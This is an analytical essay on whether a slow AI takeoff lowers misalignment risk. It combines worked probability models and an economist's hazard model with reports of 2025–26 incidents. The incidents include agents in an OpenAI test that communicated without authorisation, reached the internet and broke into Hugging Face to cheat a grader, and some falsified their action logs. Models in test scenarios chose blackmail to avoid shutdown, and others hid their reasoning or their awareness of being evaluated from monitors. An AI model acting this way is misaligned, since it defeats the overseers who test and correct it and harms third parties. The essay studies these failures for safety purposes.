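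Another problem is complacency. As AI gets steadily more capable and nothing terrible happens, people may dismiss the danger as alarmism. They would have some reason to relax, since the overall risk falls with each uneventful step, but the risk at the next step can rise at the same time. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that AI never becomes dangerous and a 50% chance that it becomes dangerous, and immediately causes a catastrophe, at one of the next ten steps in ability, each equally likely. Each step starts with a 5% chance of being the dangerous one. After five uneventful steps, the probability that a catastrophe will ever happen should fall from 50% to 33%. But the probability that it happens at the next step should rise from 5% to 6.7%, because five possibilities have been ruled out and each remaining one is now more likely.

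### Repair and concealment

In a slow takeoff, many parts of the alignment problem would first appear as ordinary product defects. A company whose agents delete tests will lose customers, so it has a reason to work on the fault even if nobody there has thought about catastrophe. Far more people would therefore work on these problems than the small group worried about extinction. Some safety techniques are also an obvious next step for any AI company. If its engineers already use AI to answer questions and find bugs, they will probably use it to check the output of newer AI.

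However, this incentive applies only to faults that customers and evaluators can see. Developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Field quotes Hinton's objection that producing answers people like "is not the same as ensuring that it is pursuing goals we intended". A company will keep adjusting its product until complaints stop, but it has much less reason to look for faults that nobody complains about. Each adjustment may also introduce new faults that are harder to see.

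Suppose the coding agent deletes tests on 10% of its tasks and evaluators catch four-fifths of these cases, so they see a rate of 8%. The company penalises every case they catch. The observed rate drops to zero if the agent learns to leave the tests alone, but also if it learns to delete them only in ways that the evaluators miss. The training scores are the same in both cases, but in the second the true rate could still be 10%.

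More time would expose some of these hidden faults, since customers may find what evaluators missed. To see how much this helps, suppose a design has five independent faults, any one of which would eventually cause a catastrophe if it remained. Each has a 20% chance of being impossible to find by testing. Testers have a 50% chance per year of finding each of the others, and they properly fix whatever they find.

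| Years of testing before the system becomes dangerous | Chance that at least one fault remains |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99% |
| 2 | 92% |
| 5 | 72% |
| 10 | 67.4% |
| No limit | 67.2% |

The first five years of testing make a large difference, but the next five add little. Sceptics of the level claim emphasise the last row. They think the outcome depends on whether there are fatal faults that testing will never find, and that with many possible faults, it would be surprising if testing could find every fatal one. Defenders can answer that their claim needs only some chance that testing can find every fatal fault. In this example that chance is about a third, which is enough to make a slow takeoff much safer than a fast one. If at least one undetectable fatal fault were certain to exist, extra testing would not make a catastrophe less likely.

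The figures are invented, but they show where the two sides disagree. The sceptics can still accept that extra time helps with some work. A mathematical theory of how models work could reveal faults that testing can't, and researchers need years to develop one. But it isn't clear that they need powerful AI to experiment on during those years, so a later start might help this work as much as a slower takeoff would.

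### From weaker systems to stronger ones

In the most hopeful version of the argument, each generation of AI helps align the next. Supporters think evaluating alignment research is much easier than doing it, so people could check an AI assistant's proposals even if they couldn't have come up with them. They also think the assistant could be a fairly narrow system that isn't dangerous in itself. If progress is continuous, each generation would only have to help align a successor slightly more capable than itself.

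However, many small steps can carry more total risk than one large step. Suppose a single leap to very capable AI would carry a 20% risk of catastrophe. If developers cover the same distance in ten steps, the total risk is lower only if the risk per step averages less than about 2.2%, roughly a ninth of the risk of the leap. At 3% per step, the total is 26%. There is good reason to expect each step to be less risky than the leap, since engineers can reason more easily about a system that closely resembles the last one. But the comparison assumes that developers assess the risks carefully before every step.

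Many corrections are also too specific to carry over. Engineers could give a self-driving car a thousand separate patches, including one that makes it pay more attention to street signs, and learn almost nothing about how to keep an AI accountant honest. They need to understand why the system went wrong to learn something that carries over. Christiano takes a similar view of current methods, according to *Paul Christiano*, Patel's (2026) introduction to a November interview. He thinks fixing reward hacks and building better graders will help for the next few generations of models, but that no single approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence.

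A deeper objection is that the first AI system able to defeat humanity will be in a situation that no earlier system was in. A weaker system with bad goals gains nothing by rebelling, because people would shut it down. If it can plan ahead, it has a reason to behave well until it could rebel successfully, and then to rebel, which is known as the treacherous turn. All the evidence from earlier systems would then come from cases in which behaving well served the system's goals, whatever they were. In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith (2025) calls contexts in which successful rogue behaviour is a genuine option "dangerous inputs". Developers can safely test a system only on other inputs, but its motives must also prevent rogue behaviour on the dangerous ones.

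The LessWrong post *Argue about Risk Management Speed, not p(doom)* (2026) adds that a superintelligent model, besides possibly being very different from its predecessors, could kill or impoverish billions of people quickly and would be hard to alter after its wide release. Both problems make trial and error less reliable, because it requires people to survive an error and be able to change the design afterwards.

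Cotton-Barratt and Ord expect a slow takeoff to produce many competing AI systems, which they argue would make the world less vulnerable to a treacherous turn or to the failure of any single system. A system that could defeat humans still couldn't count on winning if other AI systems of similar ability would resist it. Developers might then learn from failed attempts. This works only if the systems don't share the same faults, and they might well share them if companies train them by similar methods on similar data. Cotton-Barratt and Ord don't think it is clear that having many competing systems is good overall.

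I think the treacherous turn is the most serious objection to the technical part of the argument.

 The experiment that would settle it is to give a system a real chance to take over, and nobody can safely run that.

### Using the time

Cotton-Barratt and Ord gave most weight to the amount of safety work that a slow takeoff would allow. They expected that once very capable AI looked imminent, concern would spread through society until safety work had at least as much support as work on climate change. The total amount of safety work might grow to hundreds of times what people had done before.

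An increase that large matters even if nobody knows how hard the problem is. Suppose solving it takes between 1 and 1,000,000 units of research, and each tenfold range (1 to 10, 10 to 100 and so on) is equally likely to contain the true amount. Increasing the work from 100 units to 10,000 would then raise the chance of having done enough from one in three to two in three. Doubling it from 100 units would add only about five percentage points, so the argument depends on a very large increase.

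Adding people doesn't always make up for a shortage of years. If a line of research takes six years and takeoff takes five, the results arrive too late however many people join. Cotton-Barratt and Ord accept that work done in sequence has some advantages over work done in parallel, but they expect the total amount of work to matter more. A slower takeoff allows both more sequential work and more work in total.

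AI could also do much of the alignment research. If AI systems did three million researcher-years of work per year and a fifth of that went to alignment, two months would yield 100,000 researcher-years, as much as 10,000 people would do in ten years. This makes even a short delay valuable at the right moment. It also weakens the case for a takeoff lasting many years, since most of the useful work might happen in a few months near the end. People would also have to trust the AI systems doing the research or be able to check their results.

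This argument assumes that somebody decides to use the extra time, and a gradual danger makes that decision easy to postpone. Before the first nuclear test, physicists considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and concluded that it almost certainly wouldn't. Before CERN started its particle collider, scientists reviewed whether it could destroy the Earth. Both projects had a single moment to stop and check. A slow takeoff may not have one, and researchers could take each small step without a careful review because it differs so little from the last. By the time the danger is clear, businesses and governments may depend on AI too heavily to give it up.

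Competition makes stopping harder still. Gibbs reports Christiano's warning that the attitude "if I don't do this, someone else will" could produce a race to the bottom among developers. Christiano is also worried about theft. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that he said "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to extract most of their work on algorithms. If a company slowed down for safety, an adversary could steal its models or methods and take the lead, and the company could then make little use of the extra time. Christiano thinks fixing security would take at least months, and possibly 6 to 12.

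### Christiano's position in 2026

Christiano is the best-known proponent of the view that takeoff will be slow, so his recent alarm might look like evidence against the level claim. In September 2026, he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. In the November interview, he told Patel that an AI takeover was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk over the next year", and that the risk would be significantly above 10% if developers moved at full speed without precautions. He also put the chance of superintelligence within a year at perhaps one in three unless developers slowed down.

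The two one-year figures are closer than they look. Christiano described the September numbers as subjective beliefs, not the output of a precise model, and the November phrase gives only a rough order of magnitude. By ratio, 4% is closer to 10% than to 1%. Still, Christiano seems to have become more worried, and Constantin reports that he pointed to hundreds of mathematical results from OpenAI and Anthropic systems in about a month.

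Christiano's reasons support the claim that slow takeoff lowers the level of misalignment risk. He argues that a rapid intelligence explosion would make alignment technically harder and quickly raise the stakes of failure. Once AI fully automates AI research, he thinks, six months could bring more algorithmic progress than the nearly ten years since the invention of the Transformer, the design behind current language models. At that pace, if a company spent three months investigating a fault, the field would make nearly five years' worth of ordinary progress in the meantime, and the findings would describe a system already far out of date.

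So Christiano is more worried about misalignment largely because he now thinks takeoff could be fast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, observes that apart from the timing, the world Christiano describes is remarkably close to the one he might have described a decade ago. Christiano proposes deliberately slowing takeoff. Constantin reports that Christiano wants developers to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect those algorithms. In the lectures, he argued more generally that "our brakes are not good enough" and that developers should slow down now until they have built the means to slow down later.

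But he doesn't think time alone is enough. In Patel's summary, the hope is that AI systems will work out how to control superintelligence during the intelligence explosion. Someone could agree with Christiano that a slower takeoff is safer and still think a slow one would be very dangerous.

### Which premises have to hold

Trial and error can remove a particular fault only if all five premises hold for it. If each independently had an 80% chance of holding, the chance that all five held would be only 33%. To conclude that a misalignment catastrophe is *unlikely* in a slow takeoff, one would have to believe that trial and error would remove every fault that could be fatal, or that something else would deal with the rest. The level claim requires only that, compared with a fast takeoff, a slow one prevents more catastrophes than it adds.

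The argument's premises also have to hold better in a slow takeoff than in a fast one. If companies would hide the same faults at either speed, concealment makes both takeoffs more dangerous but gives no reason to think either is safer than the other.

Extra time could also help in ways that don't rely on trial and error, and these require fewer of the premises. A visible fault that nobody knows how to fix might still persuade governments to slow or stop development. Researchers might also find a sound alignment method through theory, without learning much from the faults of weaker systems.

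| Premise | Repairing faults found in weaker systems | Slowing or stopping after a warning | Research that doesn't rely on early faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker systems show the same faults | Needed | Needed | Not needed |
| People notice them | Needed | Needed | Not needed |
| Corrections are real | Needed | Not needed at first | Needed |
| Corrections work on stronger systems | Needed | Not needed at first | Needed |
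| People use the time | Needed | Needed | Needed |

People can slow or stop AI development before they know how to correct misalignment, but this only postpones the catastrophe unless they eventually find a correction that works or never build the dangerous system. If weaker systems don't share the faults of stronger ones, or people don't notice the shared faults, theoretical research can still reduce the risk somewhat. If corrections don't carry over to stronger systems, governments that take the warning seriously can still reduce it somewhat.

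The only premise that every route needs is that people use the extra time. If they don't, a longer takeoff is no better for them than a shorter one. Concealment does the next most damage to the argument. A company that trains its agent to hide a fault leaves the fault unrepaired and removes evidence that might have persuaded a government to act. The company may then sell the agent more widely because it looks safe.

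## What warnings and corrections in 2025 and 2026 show

By late 2026, AI developers had seen enough misbehaviour from their own agents to test three of the five premises: that people notice faults, that they correct them, and that the corrections still work on more capable systems. The most serious incident happened at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, and responses to it reached the White House within three months.

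### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several of its models. It gave security problems to tens of thousands of AI agents, each meant to work alone and without internet access. Without being told to, many of them found ways to communicate, got onto the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the attack to a research model that the company never intended to release.

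The agents were trying to cheat. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 problems had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93% of the problems the agents discussed with one another were among those 198. The agents rarely gave up, and some carried on after noting in their written reasoning that attacking another company was probably unauthorised. Cheating gained them nothing, because OpenAI's grader was less strict than they assumed and would have accepted the answers most of them already had.

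This is reward hacking, the same fault as in a coding agent that deletes failing tests, and developers had plenty of early warning. OpenAI recalls a game-playing agent from a decade ago that kept collecting the same targets in a boat race instead of finishing the course. The incident supports the premise that weak systems show faults that reappear in stronger ones. But in those ten years developers had not found a lasting fix. They had patched many individual reward hacks, yet complex forms of cheating still became more common during a training run that helped produce the research model.

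OpenAI also saw early signs of this problem but didn't understand them. An agent sent the first unauthorised message to other agents on 12 May, during training. In late May, a team at the company observed such messages and some forbidden internet access. In early July, the agents' activity brought down an internal service, and the security team closed the holes it knew about and rebuilt the service. The people leading that response didn't realise how much the agents were communicating or why it mattered. OpenAI resumed its tests, and by 8 July the agents were in contact again. Hugging Face announced a break-in on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and the company linked the alarm to the break-in the next day.

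About eight weeks passed between the first sighting and that discovery. The repair in early July removed one way for the agents to communicate but did not change their tendency to do so.

A delay like this matters more the faster AI is improving. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow by about 40% in eight weeks. If they doubled every ten days, they would grow nearly fiftyfold. This supports the level claim, provided that the delay comes mostly from people and organisations and doesn't shrink much when progress is fast. Better automated monitoring could shorten the delay.

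Feedback led to a faster response in another case. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) mentions that OpenAI had paused a different model before release, after the model escaped its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub.

### Repairs and an outside investigation

OpenAI called the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot". It locked away the research model, delayed training runs for its most advanced models, isolated its test environments more strictly and devoted more computing power to monitoring agents' written reasoning. It also tightened its alignment requirements for models at every stage of development. Mowshowitz (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, thought some of these were good practical steps, but was disappointed by how little OpenAI wrote about its decisions, its safety culture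 and its approach to alignment. In *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (Axios, 2026), researchers said that better security alone wouldn't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

OpenAI also let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, work at its offices for six days in total. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Those 700 were at most a few per cent of the agents OpenAI had launched, so even an uncommon fault can do damage.

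Some of the findings count against the premise that people notice faults. The agents researched ways to falsify the records of their actions because they expected an automated grader to read them. They did falsify records, always on a small scale, in about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated. There was also far too much material for three people to read, so they had to rely heavily on AI agents that were often unreliable.

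The investigation gave the public an independent account of what the agents did during one week in July. It didn't cover the earlier incidents in training, the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, or OpenAI's planned repairs, so the cause remains open. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked, while OpenAI emphasized their search for solutions more. Neither motive explains how training produced agents that would go so far. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a thorough investigation of such questions would require access to the models, staff and training data, and ideally experiments that remove parts of the data to see what changes. Without that, it is hard to know whether OpenAI has corrected the fault or made it harder for the agents to act on it.

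### Amodei's three steps and the White House accord

The incident also helped persuade Dario Amodei, the chief executive of rival company Anthropic, that AI was advancing too quickly. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must slow the rate at which they improve their models, and he gives two reasons. First, AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it increasingly helps build its successors. Second, a group of agents as misaligned as those at OpenAI, but more capable, could do catastrophic damage. He worries that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in losses. He adds that similar but less severe incidents have happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

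Amodei proposes three steps:

1. Each leading AI company gives outside evaluators continuing access, much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and assess how it trains its models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult and would need government support.
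3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that everyone complies.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. That step should help people notice faults, and it would allow evaluators to examine training, which METR's investigation of OpenAI did not cover. But it doesn't slow anything down by itself, because the limits on speed come in the later steps, which depend on other companies and on governments.

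Amodei thinks that slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak to show the faults that matter. He compares studying them to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. With current models, he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This is a version of the level claim in which extra time helps only once there are systems worth studying, so it favours a slower takeoff over a later start.

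On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by boards (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). President Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary. It also includes protections against AI gaining unintended access to computer systems, and Trump planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety (The Straits Times, 2026, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*).

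The accord sets no limit on the speed of AI development. In Basu's summary, the companies were to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves, and Trump also backed a rapid expansion of data centres. The accord's provision for outside evaluation is something like Amodei's first step, though such evaluation can mean much less than permanent access to a company's training process. The accord contains nothing like the limits in his second step. Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start". The text mentions possible future laws or regulations without specifying any. The companies signed about four months after the first sightings at OpenAI, which was long enough for time horizons to more than double.

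On 23 July, two members of the House of Representatives introduced a stricter proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large developers to be able to restrict or shut down their most powerful models if the Secretary of Homeland Security ordered it. But as *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out, developers would have to report only a short list of serious events, and only if these happened outside structured testing. The attack on Hugging Face began in a structured test, so OpenAI might not have had to report it.

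### Whether corrections carry over

The best evidence that a correction can carry over comes from a different fault. In 2025, Anthropic found that models from several companies sometimes did terrible things in fictional scenarios, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, trace this mostly to a gap in Anthropic's safety training. Nearly all of that training consisted of ordinary conversations, and the good behaviour it taught didn't carry over to the scenarios, where the model acted as an agent that could send emails and use other tools.

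Kutasov and colleagues then trained Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of text and measured how often it chose blackmail, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime. The table gives the average rate across these three tests. Developers measure text in tokens, which are word fragments.

| Additional training | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting temptation in similar scenarios | 30 million | 15% |
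| Similar scenarios, with more explicit ethical reasoning by the AI | 30 million | about 3% |
| More examples with such reasoning | 85 million | about 1% |
| Conversations in which the AI advises a person facing an ethical dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The last result is the most encouraging because training on advice worked as well as 28 times as much training on imitations of the test, even though giving a person advice is quite different from resisting temptation as an agent. Training on the imitations improved test scores but didn't reduce misbehaviour in separate audits covering a wider range of situations, while the model trained on advice did best in a broad audit. Kutasov and colleagues consider training on imitations risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general.

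They also trained on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave, together with stories about admirable AI systems. This reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19% in one experiment. In further experiments, the benefits of training on such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, which might have undone them.

Kutasov and colleagues don't believe these methods would stop a model from learning to reward hack if its training rewards it for doing so. Two months after they published, reward hacking led OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face.

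AI systems can now find some corrections themselves. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents developed training methods against ten known faults, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents hadn't used, in longer behavioural audits, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They outperformed the methods of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. This supports the hope that each generation of AI can help align a slightly stronger one. But people already knew how to measure all ten faults, and a model 4.7 times larger may still be unable to outwit its evaluators.

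The same correction can also have different effects on different models. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) reports that two models given identical alignment training could end up with different values if they had first been shown different documents about how they should behave. A developer who tests a correction on one model therefore can't assume it will affect the next one the same way, especially if earlier stages of training have changed.

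In December 2026, seven months after Anthropic published the work on blackmail, the company's *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reported that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with the earlier results, which showed that some kinds of training carry over much better than others. It suggests that the successes are still exceptions and that developers have to find out by experiment which corrections will last.

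### Falling rates and changing tests

Claude models have improved greatly in one evaluation of blackmail. In *Teaching Claude why*, skybrian quotes Anthropic's statement that Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail up to 96% of the time, while no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has done so.

The scores aren't equally good evidence of how the models behave elsewhere, though. Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 are the only released models that Anthropic trained on close imitations of the test. Sonnet 4.5 almost never chose blackmail, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Opus 4.5, which never chose blackmail despite having no such training. Later models' training data may also include descriptions of the test, so Kutasov and colleagues experimented on models whose initial training came before Anthropic published it.

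A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to translate a model's internal activity into ordinary language. The researchers applied it to Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but didn't say so. If this became more common in successive models, measured misbehaviour could fall even if behaviour outside tests stayed the same.

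At OpenAI, by contrast, unauthorised communication between agents and complex cheating both increased during a training run that contributed to the research model. OpenAI measured this afterwards with monitors it had improved because it now knew what to look for. The rise within that run is informative, but comparing the run's rates with those from older monitors would be misleading.

Models are becoming harder to monitor. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. As models write down less of their thinking, evaluators will miss more faults, and a lower rate of observed misbehaviour will be weaker evidence that a model has improved.

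Even a real fall in the incident rate doesn't guarantee fewer incidents. If the rate drops from 1 task in 100 to 1 in 1,000 while agents take on 100 times as many tasks, the number of incidents rises tenfold. Each incident may also be worse, because a more capable agent can do more harm before anyone stops it.

### Why the absence of a catastrophe proves little

None of these incidents was a catastrophe, which is some evidence against a very high risk but not much against a moderate one. If the risk were 30% a year, there would be a 49% chance of getting through two years without a catastrophe. This calculation also assumes a constant risk, but the systems of 2027 may be far more capable than those of 2025.

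The record also provides little evidence about who is right about the treacherous turn. An optimist expects trial and error to keep working on more capable systems, while a pessimist expects it to work only until a system could successfully rebel. Both would have predicted visible faults, partial repairs and no takeover so far. Suppose the events of 2025 and 2026 were 90% likely if the optimist is right and 80% likely if the pessimist is. Someone who initially considered the two views equally likely should now put the optimist's chance of being right at only 53%.

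Developers have learned some useful things from weaker systems. Anthropic, for example, traced blackmail to a gap in its training and found a remedy that also improved behaviour elsewhere. But developers have not reliably corrected the problems they noticed. OpenAI's agents were back in contact days after the July repair.

### Models that companies may not release

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. According to these sources, many employees in November 2026 no longer believed that the most powerful internal models could be safely released. Internal tests had shown that these models were difficult or even impossible to control. Some models hid their reasoning or gave misleading accounts of it to the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought researchers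 could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees also feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so put it at a disadvantage. It had already delayed the initial training of a recent model to do more security work. The employees were anonymous and may not be typical of their colleagues, but neither company dismissed the problem in its reply.

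If companies keep their strongest models internal, outsiders will have fewer chances to misuse them. But Anthropic is right that this doesn't make the models safe, since the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was never available to the public. Fewer people will also be able to notice the models' faults. The longer the strongest models stay internal, the more governments and independent researchers will have to rely on much less capable systems to judge the danger.

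## When more time lowers the risk and when it raises it

A company that keeps a dangerous model internal takes a risk every month it runs the model, even if it trains nothing new. A slow takeoff contains more of these months than a fast one, but it also gives researchers more time to make the models safe. It lowers the risk only if the second effect is larger.

### Adding up risk over time

The hazard is the rate at which a catastrophe occurs per unit of time, given that none has occurred yet. The hazards of all the months in a takeoff add up to the cumulative hazard, H. The probability of a catastrophe during the takeoff is then

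P = 1 − e^(−H)

where e is about 2.718. A hazard of 1% a month for a year gives H = 0.12 and a probability of about 11%. The probability is lower than H because each month's hazard matters only if no catastrophe has happened already. At 10% a month, H reaches 1.2 in a year, but the probability is 70%.

If a takeoff lasts twice as long, the total risk is lower only if the average monthly hazard falls by more than half.

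### Having a system and improving it

The economist Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, divides the hazard of a misalignment catastrophe into two parts. State hazard is the danger of having a system of a given ability, and it accumulates each month. Step hazard is the danger of training a stronger system whose properties nobody knows yet, and it accumulates with each unit of capability gained. Damon Binder's 2021 essay *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* attributes the distinction to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. OpenAI encountered both dangers in 2026, when its agents misbehaved in training and later in tests of its existing models.

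If a company pauses, step hazard stops but state hazard continues. If it carries on at half speed, each month has half as much step hazard, but there are twice as many months, so the total step hazard is the same. Slowing down therefore doesn't reduce risk by itself, and it prolongs exposure to state hazard. Safety knowledge can make slowing down worthwhile, because in Gan's model it grows over time and shrinks both hazards at every later level of capability.

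### A worked example

A simplified version of Gan's model shows how these effects combine. Suppose takeoff lasts T months and AI improves at a constant speed, covering one unit of capability in all. State hazard is h per month and step hazard is k per unit of capability, so without any learning the monthly hazard would be h + k/T. Researchers learn at a rate σ, which after t months has multiplied both hazards by e^(−σt). Adding up the whole takeoff gives

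H = (hT + k) × (1 − e^(−σT)) / (σT)

The first factor is what H would be if nobody learned anything. The rest of the formula is the average fraction of the hazard that remains as people learn. This fraction is close to 1 for a very short takeoff and approaches zero for a very long one.

The table uses the invented values k = 1, h = 0.02 and σ = 0.1. With σ at 0.1, researchers remove about a tenth of the remaining hazard each month, or about 70% in a year.

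| Length of takeoff | Both hazards | Step hazard only | State hazard only | Both hazards, no learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 57% | 53% | 9% | 67% |
| 24 months | 43% | 32% | 17% | 77% |
| 60 months | 31% | 15% | 18% | 89% |

If step hazard is the only hazard, a slower takeoff lowers the risk a great deal, because researchers know more by the time they take each step. A slower takeoff raises the risk when the only hazard is a constant state hazard, though learning stops the risk from rising much above 18%. Without learning, H is hT + k, so every extra month makes a catastrophe more likely.

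Adding a month to a short takeoff adds h of exposure, but it also delays the average step by half a month, and the learning in that time removes about kσ/2 of step hazard. Extra time therefore lowers the risk if h is less than kσ/2, which is 0.05 here. If h were 0.1 instead, a moderately slow takeoff would be riskier than a fast or very slow one, with the risk rising from 70% for a 6-month takeoff to about 73% for an 18-month one, then slowly falling to 69% at 60 months.

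The formula also assumes that researchers' knowledge depends on how much time has passed. Suppose they instead learn only by seeing more capable systems, so they know the same amount at each level of capability however long it took to reach. If they learn as much over the whole takeoff as they did in the 24-month case, the risk is 35% for a 6-month takeoff, 43% for 24 months and 57% for 60 months. With the same hazards, a longer takeoff now raises the risk instead of lowering it.

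Developers probably learn both by spending time on the systems they have and by building more capable ones. Investigating an incident like the one at OpenAI takes time whatever the pace of development, but some faults appear only in more capable systems, and waiting won't reveal them sooner. The case for slowness depends on developers having plenty of useful work to do on existing systems.

### Gan's results and their inputs

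In Gan's full model, which is more realistic than this example, takeoff runs from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Companies' computing power doubles every six months, and more capable AI speeds up research. At full speed the takeoff lasts 18 months, but after 15 months AI has covered only half of that range of capability. The last three months contain three-quarters of the cumulative hazard.

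Three companies choose how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. A shared rule sets the same amount for all three, chosen to maximise their joint value.

| How the companies set their pace | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Each races to win the market | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule, with at most a year's delay | 30 months | 47% |
| Separate choices, but speed wins no prize | 55 months | 12% |
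| Common rule, with no limit on the delay | 69 months | 6% |

These numbers follow from judgments rather than measurements, so they don't strongly support the claim that slow takeoff lowers the level of misalignment risk. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that publishes AI forecasts and policy proposals. The paper gives them "for the sake of example" and describes its writers as highly uncertain about takeoff speed and the difficulty of alignment.

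The value of time is also an input to the model. The AI Futures Project guessed that strict regulation could reduce the 75% to around 40%. Gan assumes that a one-year pause at the start of takeoff would produce that 40%, and calculates how fast researchers would have to learn. A year of learning would have to cut the hazard to 36% of its original level, which lowers H from 1.39 to 0.49. The pause itself adds about 0.02 of exposure, and the resulting 0.51 corresponds to a probability of 40%. The model can therefore be used to work out what follows if a year is worth that much, but not as evidence that it is.

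Delay may well be worth less than Gan suggests, because Gan attributes the whole improvement to it. Under the regulation in the AI Futures Project's example, outside assessors would estimate each company's risk and the government would set a maximum. Companies would then have reason to choose safer designs and better monitoring, which could make each month safer without lengthening takeoff.

Changing Gan's assumptions more easily alters how much slowing down lowers the risk than whether it does. If researchers learn a quarter more slowly than Gan assumes, the risk under an unlimited common rule is still only about 7%. If the full-speed risk is 25% instead of 75%, the common rule lowers it to about 4%. But if researchers learn nothing from extra time, slowing down raises the risk in Gan's model too.

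Gan also counts danger only during takeoff, reasoning that if the most capable AI is still under control at the end, it can help align its successors. This assumption favours fast takeoffs, because finishing sooner means less exposure. If state hazard in the simplified example continues after takeoff and researchers keep learning at the same rate, the risk from a 6-month takeoff rises from 57% to 61%, because most of its dangerous months come after takeoff ends. The risk from a 60-month takeoff stays at 31%. If researchers stopped learning and state hazard stayed constant, a catastrophe would eventually become nearly certain at any takeoff speed.

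### Early months and late months

How useful an extra month is depends on when in the takeoff it comes. It reduces all later hazard but adds a month of exposure to the systems that exist at the time. The table applies Gan's parameters to a one-month pause in the 18-month takeoff, assuming development then continues as it would have without the pause.

| When the pause happens | Later hazard removed | Hazard added during the pause |
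|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.11 | 0.002 |
| Halfway through the range of capability | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Just before the end | almost none | 0.57 |

On these assumptions, people who want to slow down should do it early. A pause at the start adds almost no risk, while a pause just before the end carries about a 44% chance of catastrophe in a single month, when there is very little left to protect.

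The AI Futures Project and Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, give the opposite advice. They think researchers learn much faster near the end, when they can study the actual system and use more capable AI to help, whereas Gan assumes they learn at a constant rate. Bostrom expects a few weeks or months of very rapid progress once such a system exists, then about a year of fairly fast progress, then diminishing returns. His advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Amodei similarly thinks that models in 2023 were too weak to be worth slowing down for.

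A late pause can be a good idea, but only if it also reduces exposure to the system. Even fast learning may not justify a pause if the system stays in use while people study it. The AI Futures Project points out that if a company catches a model trying to align its successor to itself, slowing down probably helps, but the company really needs to take the model out of use until it has a remedy. A less drastic way to reduce state hazard is to keep the model in a secure data centre, with other AI systems monitoring it.

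A fixed monthly limit on risk still lets the total risk grow as takeoff gets longer. The AI Futures Project calculates that its 40% figure corresponds to roughly 1% a month for each of three companies. At that rate, the chance of catastrophe is 42% over 18 months and would be 83% over five years. If people use a monthly limit to justify a longer takeoff, they have to make the limit stricter.

### Slow by nature and slow by choice

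A takeoff can be slow because the technology is hard to improve, or because people decide to hold it back. The extra months may be much more useful in one case than in the other.

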